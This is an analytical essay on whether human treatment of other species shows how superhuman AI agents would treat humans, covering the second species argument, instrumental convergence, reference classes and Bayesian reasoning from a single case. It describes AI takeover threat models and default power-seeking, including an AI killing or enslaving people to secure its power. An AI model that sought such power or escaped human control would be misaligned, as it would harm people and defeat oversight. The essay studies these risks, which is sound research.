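# What human treatment of other species can and cannot show about artificial agents

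## What do people infer from the way humans treat other species?

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species to have gained lasting power over nearly all others. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it, and the survival of many large animals now depends on human laws, markets and tastes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history to try to predict what would happen if machines became more capable than people.

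People who reason from how humans treat other species mostly make predictions about artificial agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals over many steps. An example is a program that takes an objective in ordinary language, plans how to meet it, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. If such agents came to exceed humans in most abilities, humans might be in roughly the position that other animals are in today. Some people conclude that AI would displace us, and others that it would spare us, since humans also set up wildlife reserves. Both groups rely on a single case, the human species, as evidence of how a dominant kind of agent treats weaker ones.

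### The second species argument

The pessimistic inference usually goes by the name of the second species argument. The research group AI Impacts includes it in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of reasons to think that AI could cause human extinction or some comparable and permanent loss. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
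2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

The best-known comparison is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humankind's fate would likewise depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later spoke of "the gorilla problem". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told TIME in 2023 that people should "ask a chicken" if they want to know what a takeover by something smarter feels like.

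Some people who make remarks like these acknowledge that they are meant to be quick. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth and the conclusion that this is scary. Carlsmith calls the argument very far from airtight but values it as an aid to intuition.

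Richard Ngo, who named the argument, gives a much fuller version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Ngo argues that each of four claims has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it: humans will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future.

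This version of the argument relies little on other animals. In the report's conclusion, Ngo's reasons for expecting large-scale and conflicting goals are mostly about machine learning: many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are too crude for desires as complicated as ours. Ngo uses the human case mainly as evidence that intelligence brings control. He compares AI development with human evolution throughout, and grants that the two are not fully analogous, but thinks humans are the best example we have of a generally intelligent agent.

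Most of the objections AI Impacts records are to the link between ability and dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a longer treatment on the group's wiki, adds that a calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic but dominates nobody. Human dominance may also come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store knowledge and pass it on.

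The point about culture weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because AI systems can copy themselves and share what they learn, and Ngo expects these interactions among many AIs to matter. Elephants are harder for the argument to explain. A defender can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants have not. That may well be right, but it leaves humans as the argument's only example of a species above the threshold.

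### The hopeful inference

The optimistic inference has no settled name and people rarely write it out. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans are far more powerful than other animals.
2. Humans nevertheless protect some weaker species, even at some cost to themselves.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI would stand to humans as humans stand to those species.
4. So such an AI may protect humans.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, suggested that an AI built to understand the universe would also want humanity to continue. Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and they are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope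 for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to grow.

In 2018, Musk had used the same apes to make the opposite point. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and that even their jungles are now so confined that they resemble big cages. He called that one possible outcome for humans. The same patch of forest could be called a protected zone or a big cage, and chimpanzees' circumstances did not change enough in eight years to explain why he drew a different lesson.

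Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to the hope that AI will want to preserve humans as humans want to preserve nature. Their main answer is that an AI will end up with strange desires of its own, and that the human wish to preserve nature is an accident of human psychology that there is little reason to expect in a machine. Even in humans, they argue, the wish is inconsistent and mixed with every other value, so that many people would happily redesign a parasite that eats its host alive. If an AI did acquire a similarly mixed wish, it might preserve humans in some altered form, for instance with loneliness edited out.

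Some people point out that horses survived the arrival of the car. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* replies that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that horse numbers fell by more than 80 percent from their peak around 1910, a decline that would be the worst event in history if it happened to humans.

The horse figures and the altered humans make the hopeful conclusion less attractive, but they are consistent with the inference, because an AI that reduces or alters humanity has still chosen to keep it. Only the claim that AI desires will be unlike human ones counts directly against the inference, because if it is true, humans are not a good guide to what a powerful agent wants.

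### The premise both inferences share

That denial counts against both arguments. "Humans dominate weaker species" and "humans protect some weaker species" are both statements about humans. Predicting how AI will behave from either one requires the further premise that humans are representative of powerful agents, at least in the relevant respect. Both arguments omit this premise, and their conclusions don't follow without it.

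Statisticians would call this a question about the *reference class*, the group of cases used to estimate what a new case will do. A well-chosen class can be very useful. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes writing a textbook with a team that guessed the work would take about two years. He then asked one member, a curriculum expert named Seymour, how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight, and nobody ever used it, as Jason Collins notes in *The outside view*. Seymour's rough count was more accurate than the team's forecast because he knew of several such teams and they resembled Kahneman's in the things that slow a textbook down.

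A reference class can also mislead even when it contains many cases. The Victorian logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. An insurer who used the survival rate for all fifty-year-old Englishmen would greatly overestimate that chance, even with excellent data, because the class ignores the most important fact about Smith, his tuberculosis.

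Superhuman AI fits into several classes that lead to different conclusions, and nothing in the human record settles which class is right. If AI belongs with dominant species, the class has one known member, humans, and how much one member can show is a separate statistical question. But AI is also software, and AI Impacts notes that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. AI could also be classed with companies, which are more competent than any individual but which individuals mostly manage to keep in check.

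A second difficulty is the *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs because some cases are more likely than others to survive, be noticed or be cited. Someone who judges the builders of 1700 by the houses still standing will overrate them, because the bad houses fell down long ago. Discussion of conservation is distorted in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that people get upset about pandas while the giant earwig dies out almost unnoticed. Someone looking for an example of human mercy will probably think of the panda.

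### Is dominance more typical than mercy?

Anyone who accepts the second species argument but rejects the hopeful inference needs to explain why powerful agents would tend to share humans' dominance but not their mercy. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they value for their own sake) share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it with two stock examples, a machine that exists to fetch coffee and another that exists to make paperclips. Neither can do its job if someone destroys it, so each has a reason to stay in operation, whatever else it cares about. Both have similar reasons to acquire resources and information.

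Tarsney suggests that most of these shared goals are forms of *power-seeking*, that is, gaining or keeping resources, options and control over others. *Default power-seeking* is the claim that capable artificial agents will seek power over humans unless something specific prevents it. The claim allows for agents that do not seek power, but it implies that someone must act to produce them. Mercy towards weaker species has no comparable argument behind it, or at least no equally familiar one, which is why many writers regard mercy, rather than power-seeking, as accidental.

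Whether instrumental convergence can support so strong a conclusion is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's standard statement of the thesis combines two claims, that certain things would help an agent with almost any goal and that agents will therefore tend to pursue those things. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own.

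If this reasoning is sound, it would be a reason to expect AI to dominate even if humans had never met gorillas or any other species. How humans have treated other species is then at most a check on the reasoning. Whether that history supports it is less obvious than it looks, partly because humans did more than take power over animals.

### Taking power and using it

Discussions of humans and animals often mix up two questions. The question of control is whether a more capable agent will take power over weaker ones, and the question of treatment is how it will behave towards them once it has power. Bostrom's remark about the gorillas is only about control, because their fate depends on humans whether humans fell the forest or replant it. Hinton's chicken example relies on how people treat chickens.

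The two AI Impacts versions of the second species argument have different conclusions. The short list ends with AI dominating humans. The wiki version says that humans will lose control over the future and that the future will lose most of its value, as though the second followed from the first. Carlsmith's longer argument about AI risk is more careful. In Thorstad's presentation, it has separate premises for AI systems seeking power, for humanity losing its power as a result, and for that loss being a catastrophe.

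Tarsney mentions several ways to defend the last of these. Losing control might be terrible in itself, however kindly the AI behaved. A powerful AI might achieve its final goals, and those might involve turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best route to power might be to kill or enslave anyone who could threaten it. How the AI would treat people hardly matters to the first defence, but the other two depend on it almost entirely.

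A person can consistently expect humans to lose control of AI and still hope that it will treat them well, as Musk does. He told Patel that humans will not be in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are. In another interview, from CEO Interviews (2026), he again used chimpanzees as the comparison, saying it is hard to imagine them in charge of humans. He still thinks that an AI with the right values would want humanity to flourish. Loss of control is already part of the hopeful comparison, since animals do not run wildlife reserves. The distinction between control and treatment also applies to relations between countries. AI Impacts observes that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

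Humans have prevailed over almost every animal that competed with them for land. But all those victories follow from one rise to dominance, and they do not show whether people wanted power over animals or gained it while clearing fields for crops. Human treatment of animals has varied far more than the outcome of these contests. Humans raise chickens for slaughter, guard gorillas and try to eliminate mosquitoes that carry malaria. Researchers can ask which animals fare better and why, although every answer will describe the preferences of a single kind of agent. Someone who trusts the comparison with chimpanzees on the question of control therefore needs a separate argument before relying on it for the question of treatment.

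## How much can one observed case show?

How far one case should change someone's mind depends on what that person believed beforehand and on how well each rival hypothesis predicts the case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, keeps these apart. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

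odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin without looking, tosses it once and gets heads. Heads is certain with the two-headed coin and has a probability of 1/2 with the fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 2:1. The odds started even, so they are now 2:1 that the coin is two-headed, a probability of 2/3. If the drawer had held 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, the same toss would have moved the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, and the probability from 1% to about 2%.

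### One positive case under different priors

The same method can be applied to humans and animals. The unknown is the share of dominant kinds of agent that spare weaker ones, meaning that they deliberately protect at least some of them and give something up to do so. Humans are one positive case. Every other dominant kind of agent is hypothetical, since nobody has met a dominant species from another planet or a dominant machine.

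A *uniform* prior treats every share of sparing agents among dominant agents, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. Before any observation, it gives a probability of 1/2 that a newly discovered dominant agent would be a sparing one. The human case then weights each possible share in proportion to its size, because a positive case is twice as probable if the share is 0.8 as if it is 0.4. Averaging over the weighted shares raises the probability to 2/3. This follows Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of positive cases and two to the total number of cases before dividing.

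Other priors are easiest to write as *Beta distributions*. In Beta(a, b), a and b act like counts of imaginary earlier cases, a of them positive and b negative. The estimate starts at a/(a + b) and moves to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) after one real positive case. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Beta(1/2, 1/2) puts extra weight on shares near 0 and near 1, which suits someone who suspects dominant agents nearly all behave alike. Its estimate moves from 1/2 to 3/4. Beta(1, 99) suits someone who thinks mercy is a rare accident. Its estimate moves from 1% to 2/101, or just under 2%, the same answer as for the drawer of 100 coins.

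After one observation, people's estimates are 2/3, 3/4 or 2%, depending on their prior (what they believed beforehand). The estimate changes by the variance of the prior (a measure of how spread out it is) divided by its average, so if two people start with the same estimate, the less certain one moves further.

There is no single agreed prior for expressing complete ignorance about an unknown success rate. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) discusses three candidates. Two are the uniform prior and Beta(1/2, 1/2), which statisticians derive from a general rule of Harold Jeffreys. The third and most extreme, named after J. B. S. Haldane, concentrates its weight near 0 and 1. The reasoning is that a process either almost always succeeds or almost never does, because a success rate of one half would require unlikely fine-tuning. All three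 priors are symmetric between high and low rates. As a prior approaches Haldane's, though, a single positive case moves the estimate from 1/2 to nearly 1.

A correct calculation of this kind can also be badly misleading. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States except that she was born in Wales. If she starts with a uniform prior over the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Someone born in Monaco, home to about four people in every million, can reach 3/4 for Monaco in much the same way. Brewer and colleagues see no mistake in the reasoning, because any method of inference misleads the few people who get unrepresentative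 evidence. Applied to the human case, the uniform prior likewise gives a probability of 3/4 that most dominant kinds of agent spare weaker ones, but humans cannot tell from their own case whether they are as unusual among dominant species as people born in Monaco are among people.

Pessimists can use the same arithmetic. Humans have displaced many species and protected some, so they are also one positive case of a dominant agent that displaces weaker ones. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next such agent will do the same is again 2/3. The two results are compatible because one agent can do both, but anyone who relies on the first has no statistical reason to reject the second.

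### Where a single case is strong

One observed case is good evidence that something is not extremely rare, but poor evidence of how common it is. If half of all dominant kinds of agent spare weaker ones, the chance that humans would do so was 1/2. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance was 1/1,000. Observing that humans spare weaker species therefore favours the higher rate by 500 to 1. Someone who began at 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate would end at 5 to 1 in favour of the higher. But the same observation favours a rate of 1 over a rate of 1/2 by only 2 to 1.

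The Beta(1, 99) prior still moved by only one percentage point because it gives rates near 1/2 so little probability that even a ratio of 500 to 1 cannot make them credible. The human case mostly shifts belief from rates well below 1% to rates of 2% or 3%.

The 500 to 1 figure also holds only if the case could have turned out differently. If a selection effect guarantees that people will see a merciful dominant species whatever the true rate, the observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

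Even a small chance of such a selection effect greatly weakens the evidence against very low rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people would have had a merciful species to observe regardless of the rate, and a 99% chance that humans are a fair draw. The observation then has a probability of about 0.505 if the rate is 1/2 and about 0.011 if the rate is 1/1,000, so the ratio between them falls from 500 to about 46. With a 10% chance of selection, it falls to about 5. How strongly the human case counts against very low rates therefore depends mostly on how sure one can be that nothing selected it.

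### Life on Earth as a single case

Researchers have studied inference from one case most thoroughly in connection with the origin of life. They know of one planet with life and want to know how readily life begins on similar planets. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the mere existence of life on Earth is not evidence either way, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began, whether life begins easily or only with great difficulty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the observation leaves the prior unchanged.

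Life appeared early in Earth's history, and many scientists took this as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) quantified this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They modelled the origin of life as an event with a constant chance per unit of time, as in radioactive decay. They also allowed for the billions of years that evolution may need to produce intelligent observers. If evolution needs that long, observers will exist only on planets where life started fairly early, however rare such planets are.

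In the "optimistic" scenario, life could have begun at any time in a 3-billion-year period and still have led to observers by now. It began within the first 200 million years. If life hardly ever starts, but did start once during that period, every moment was equally likely, so the chance of so early a start was 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. If life starts easily, an early start was almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 15. With more conservative dates, life took up to 800 million of the 900 million years available, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

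Spiegel and Turner then showed how much the prior matters. A prior uniform over the rate at which life begins led to near certainty that the rate is high, while one uniform over the average waiting time led to near certainty that the rate is low. In both cases the evidence hardly altered the prior. The evidence made much difference only to a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten, and this still left a 12% chance that life begins less than once per billion years on a suitable planet. That chance grows if the prior allows still lower rates.

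These results show that a uniform prior is not neutral. A uniform prior over rates and a uniform prior over waiting times lead to opposite conclusions, though both seem to express ignorance. According to Spiegel and Turner, an earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis owed its conclusion that life is probably common largely to an unstated uniform prior. The same objection applies to the 2/3 figure for merciful agents.

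Kipping responded by comparing only likelihoods and treating the time that evolution needs as another unknown. The undisputed fossil evidence favoured a fast origin over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1, and more disputed chemical traces favoured it by at least 8.7 to 1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) raises the ratio to about 13 to 1, using a newer estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. This is an advance because people with different priors can agree on such a ratio, but they still need a prior to turn it into a probability. Someone who initially thought a slow origin 100 times more likely than a fast one would still favour it by nearly 8 to 1 after applying the 13 to 1 ratio.

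Researchers still disagree about Carter's original point. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that Carter's reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence. If a coin has landed heads three times in a row, those results are already known whether or not the coin is fair, yet they are still evidence about the coin. Whitmire proposes asking how probable the evidence was before it occurred. Before life began on Earth, it was almost certain to appear if life usually takes much less time to start than planets stay habitable, but had a chance below 1/10 if life usually takes much longer. On this view, our existence favours an easy origin by more than 10 to 1.

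The coin is a poor analogy because someone would have seen the tosses however they fell, but nobody would have seen a lifeless Earth. Whitmire offers a closer one, in which a person's existence is evidence that their parents were not using contraception, even though someone who was never conceived could not have asked about it. But the world contains both couples who use contraception and couples who don't, so a count of everyone alive would find more children of the second group. If starting life is hard, it is presumably hard on every Earth-like planet, so we could not make a similar count of observers from planets where life starts easily and planets where it rarely does.

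Brewer and colleagues calculate how much the selection matters. If life is more common, there are more chances for a person exactly like Alice to exist. If she considers only that, and starts with equal weight on each power of ten for the rate, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable sites, without observing any planets. But if she also treats herself as one observer picked from all those who exist, doubling the number of observers doubles the chance that someone like her exists and halves the chance that she is the one picked, so the two effects cancel. She then learns only that observers exist somewhere, which is evidence only against rates so low that the universe would probably have no observers.

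The case for including that extra step depends partly on judging the 99.9% absurd, and not every philosopher does. Still, it does seem too easy to learn how common life is on other planets from inside a cell. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that life's early start does not rule out low rates of life arising.

Selection bias affects the evidence about human control of other species more than the evidence about human treatment of them. A species that writes books about its own dominance has almost certainly become dominant already, since writing books depends on farms, cities and spare time. If intelligent species usually stayed marginal, the marginal ones would not be writing about it. Human dominance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence tends to bring power. By contrast, humans could have written just as many books without founding wildlife reserves or protecting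 gorillas, though they did have to leave enough plants and animals alive to eat.

Spiegel and Turner point out that a second, independent origin of life, on Mars for instance, would be much stronger evidence than the first, because we could have existed without it. The counterpart here would be a second species that became dominant independently of ours.

### From humans to artificial agents

Kipping cautions that the 13 to 1 odds apply to planets with conditions like the early Earth's, and such planets may be rare. Similarly, the arithmetic so far concerns dominant kinds of agent in general, and it applies to artificial agents only if the same underlying rate governs both them and humans.

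Suppose there is only a 20% chance that they do. If they do, the uniform-prior estimate for AI rises to 2/3. If they do not, it stays at 1/2. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2, or about 0.53. Other priors move by correspondingly small amounts:

| Prior | Before the human case | After it, if AI is certainly in the same population | After it, with a 20% chance that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
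| Uniform | 50% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |

This mixture assumes that the human case is either fully relevant to AI or irrelevant, that the same prior applies to AI whether or not AI shares a population with humans, and that seeing how humans behave does not change the 20%. It also leaves out selection effects. To model partial relevance instead, one could count the human case as a fifth of an observation, which with a uniform prior gives 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. The two models differ by less than two percentage points.

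The single case loses much more of its force where it was strongest, in the comparison between a rate of 1 in 2 and a rate of 1 in 1,000. If there is an 80% chance that human behaviour has nothing to do with that of artificial agents, humans could easily have turned out merciful even if AI almost never will. On the uniform prior, the probability of seeing merciful humans is 0.5 if the AI rate is 1 in 2, and about 0.4 if it is 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio falls from 500 to 1.25. Human mercy can therefore rule out a merciless AI only if human behaviour is very likely to carry over to artificial agents, and that depends on how developers make them.

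### The reference class problem

The 20% was only an illustration, and no amount of data about humans could supply the real figure. To choose it, we have to decide how far AI belongs in the same class as humans. Any case belongs to many classes with different rates, as Venn's Englishman with tuberculosis did.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision, not only those that define probability as a frequency, as people often assume. An account that allows any consistent set of personal degrees of belief avoids the problem, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on those beliefs. Hájek proposes that probabilities are always conditional. Smith has no single probability of reaching sixty-one, only a probability given his age, or given his age and his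 tuberculosis. This removes the question of which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which condition to rely on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief does not help until one knows which objective facts should constrain it.

Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make many predictions and can check them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can limit the problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. The arrival of AI more capable than humans is a single case.

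The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument furthest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss of a coin. Past accidents are a good guide for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on the data they choose. Political upheavals are harder to predict, though a country's exit from the euro can still be grouped with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. They think human extinction caused by AI is so far beyond these cases that it has no usable reference class. They explicitly reject animal extinctions, along with the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, because none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of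 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, though they accept that one can in principle assign probabilities to unique events. They cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while experienced forecasters had a median of 0.38%. Track records cannot show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who rounds every tiny probability up to 1%. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes what they see as the median outcome for AI without attempting to quantify probabilities.

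This is a convincing criticism of precise extinction forecasts, but it is a weaker objection to using the human record to study how a dominant agent would treat others. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the central uncertainties to be whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Evidence about how humans treat gorillas isn't needed to answer the first. The human record could still be slightly informative about what a dominant agent does once it has power, even if it cannot show how likely such an agent is to exist.

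*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a direct reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on events that lack a clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but it is still worth estimating how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the risk of another use. Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the full-scale invasion in February 2022. With probabilities, people could follow the change and say in advance what would alter their minds.

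That argument works well for forecasting a crisis that produces fresh evidence every week, but the human treatment of animals produces hardly any such evidence. For example, another year of gorilla conservation will not show whether machines resemble us. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) starts from the lack of empirical evidence about AI catastrophes and recommends that analysts use other tools for handling uncertainty as well as asking experts for probabilities.

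In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff uses many rough reference classes, including newly intelligent species, past inventions and defective products, to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, that the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which classes a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate.

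The range includes both a remote danger and an emergency, so it does not refute the complaint about unreliable numbers. Some of its figures also depend on the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior that Freitas-Groff uses to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the choice of prior matters a great deal, since nobody has ever observed human extinction. The comparison between classes is more useful than the range because it shows that estimates of the danger from AI rise as people give more weight to what humans have done to other animals.

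## Is humanity one case or many?

One way to learn more from a single case is to find others like it. Some other animals are intelligent, and some have spread into places where the local wildlife had no defence against them. Another way is to count each human society, period or person as a separate case.

### Averaging humans with other apes

Freitas-Groff makes a detailed attempt to count other species as cases. One reference class in the study is the arrival of a "relatively superintelligent" species, meaning one with important abilities that its neighbours lack. Freitas-Groff uses the share of those neighbours that died out to estimate the chance that humans would die out after superhuman AI arrives.

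About half of all species of megafauna, very large animals such as mammoths, died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after humans arrived. Counting humans alone would therefore give an estimate of 50%. But Freitas-Groff also wants to count other intelligent species. Other primates, especially the great apes, have large frontal lobes and include some well-known tool users, yet Freitas-Groff knows of none that has caused an extinction. Averaging over the eight great ape species, including humans, divides the 50% by eight and gives 6.25%. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

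Freitas-Groff does the same with genera (groups of closely related species), of which there are four among the great apes and 72 among the primates, and with other sets of victims:

| What died out or is projected to | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
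| All mammal species, within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Averaging across intelligent species is a reasonable way to correct for the selection effect on evidence about dominance. Researchers first choose species for their intelligence and then count how many became dominant, and most of those species did not.

To turn these figures into a risk over fifty years, Freitas-Groff has to assume how fast AI would act, since the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would take as long as a biological species, in which case the human record implies no extinctions in the first fifty years. The other half goes to the assumption that the amount of computation matters more than the number of years. AI could then do in fifty years what took humans all of their history, and the full estimates would apply.

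With some figures for invasive mammals added, the estimates run from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%. Their weighted geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small estimates, is 0.524%. (A later table in the same document has 8.24% and 0.907%.)

Most of that wide range comes from arithmetic rather than from disagreement among many observations. In each row of the table, only the first figure describes extinctions, and the other two divide it by a number that Freitas-Groff chose. The maximum of 67% counts genera, while the headline 50% counts species. If biologists split one of the two gorilla species into two, the great ape figure would drop from 6.25% to about 5.6%, even though the gorillas' behavior had not changed.

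The zeros for other primates are also slightly too low. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, the red colobus monkey population fell by about 89% over 33 years. *Primate population dynamics over 32.9 years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* attributes the decline mainly to hunting by the chimpanzees there, who form the largest chimpanzee community on record. *Influence of chimpanzee predation on the red colobus population at Ngogo*, a separate analysis of births and deaths, also found that the hunting was unsustainable.

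That decline was local, but other primates have done more damage. *Introduced non-hominid primates impact biodiversity and livelihoods* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) counts 37 primate species, none of them great apes, that now live on islands or in mainland areas outside their natural range. It links them to at least 69 extinctions or local disappearances of other species.

Adding these losses would hardly change the averages, because humans have caused so many more. But the losses show that an animal's effect depends on where it is as well as how clever it is. The same kinds of monkey may do little harm in their native forests.

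### What the divisor assumes

Dividing by eight amounts to giving AI a 1 in 8 chance of affecting humans as humans affected the megafauna, and a 7 in 8 chance of affecting humans as little as gorillas and orangutans affected the megafauna. Dividing by 450 lowers the chance of a human-like effect to 1 in 450. It also means treating each of hundreds of monkey and lemur species as being as good a guide as humans to a machine that, by assumption, outperforms humans at most things. Someone who knew only that the machine was more capable than people would be unlikely to expect it to behave like a lemur.

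The division fails altogether if dominance requires some threshold of ability that only humans have crossed. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but that the fate of the mice was never in the chimpanzees' hands. This is the same objection as the one about elephants and beetles, and a threshold would answer it the same way, because chimpanzees and mice would both be below it. The division would then be like seeing seven pans of lukewarm water and one of boiling water, and concluding that water on an even hotter stove has a 1 in 8 chance of boiling.

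The threshold matters even if it is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that a threshold exists and that superhuman AI would be above it. The estimate for megafauna species is then halfway between the undivided 50% and the divided figure. This is 28% with a divisor of eight and 25% with a divisor of 450, so the choice of divisor now makes very little difference, where before it made a 56-fold difference. Even a 10% chance of a threshold raises the primate figure from 0.11% to about 5%.

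The human record offers some support for a threshold. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* reports that people hunt, fish or collect about 15,000 vertebrate species, more than a third of the total. They exploit up to 300 times as many species as comparable predators over areas of the same size. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so if power rose steadily with brain size, we would expect a much smaller gap.

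It is less clear which ability would have to cross the threshold. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) points out that problem-solving and other elements of intelligence occur in many branches of the animal kingdom, and that anthropologists struggle to find a single uniquely human trait that explains human technology. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) goes further and places human intelligence on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, with nothing special about the human point. That paper is about a different threshold, the level at which AI might begin to improve itself rapidly, and it allows that a tipping point could exist somewhere. Gradual gains in ability could also have sudden effects. Small improvements in memory and teaching could add up until each generation learns more from the last than it forgets,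 after which knowledge accumulates.

If humans are the only species above the threshold, they may be the reason. Researchers debate whether modern humans drove other human species, notably the Neanderthals, to extinction. If they did, they removed what might have become the second case. Any species that eliminates its closest rivals will end up as the only example of its kind, even if the threshold was easy to cross. The Neanderthals would also be a closer match than mammoths for humans facing AI, because they were nearly as capable as the people who replaced them and wanted many of the same things. But they were our close relatives, so a second case drawn from them would have been far from independent.

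### Invasive species and early life

Freitas-Groff includes invasive mammals because AI might resemble them in one way, by suddenly bringing new abilities to a place that is not used to them. On islands, each introduced mammal predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no such effect.

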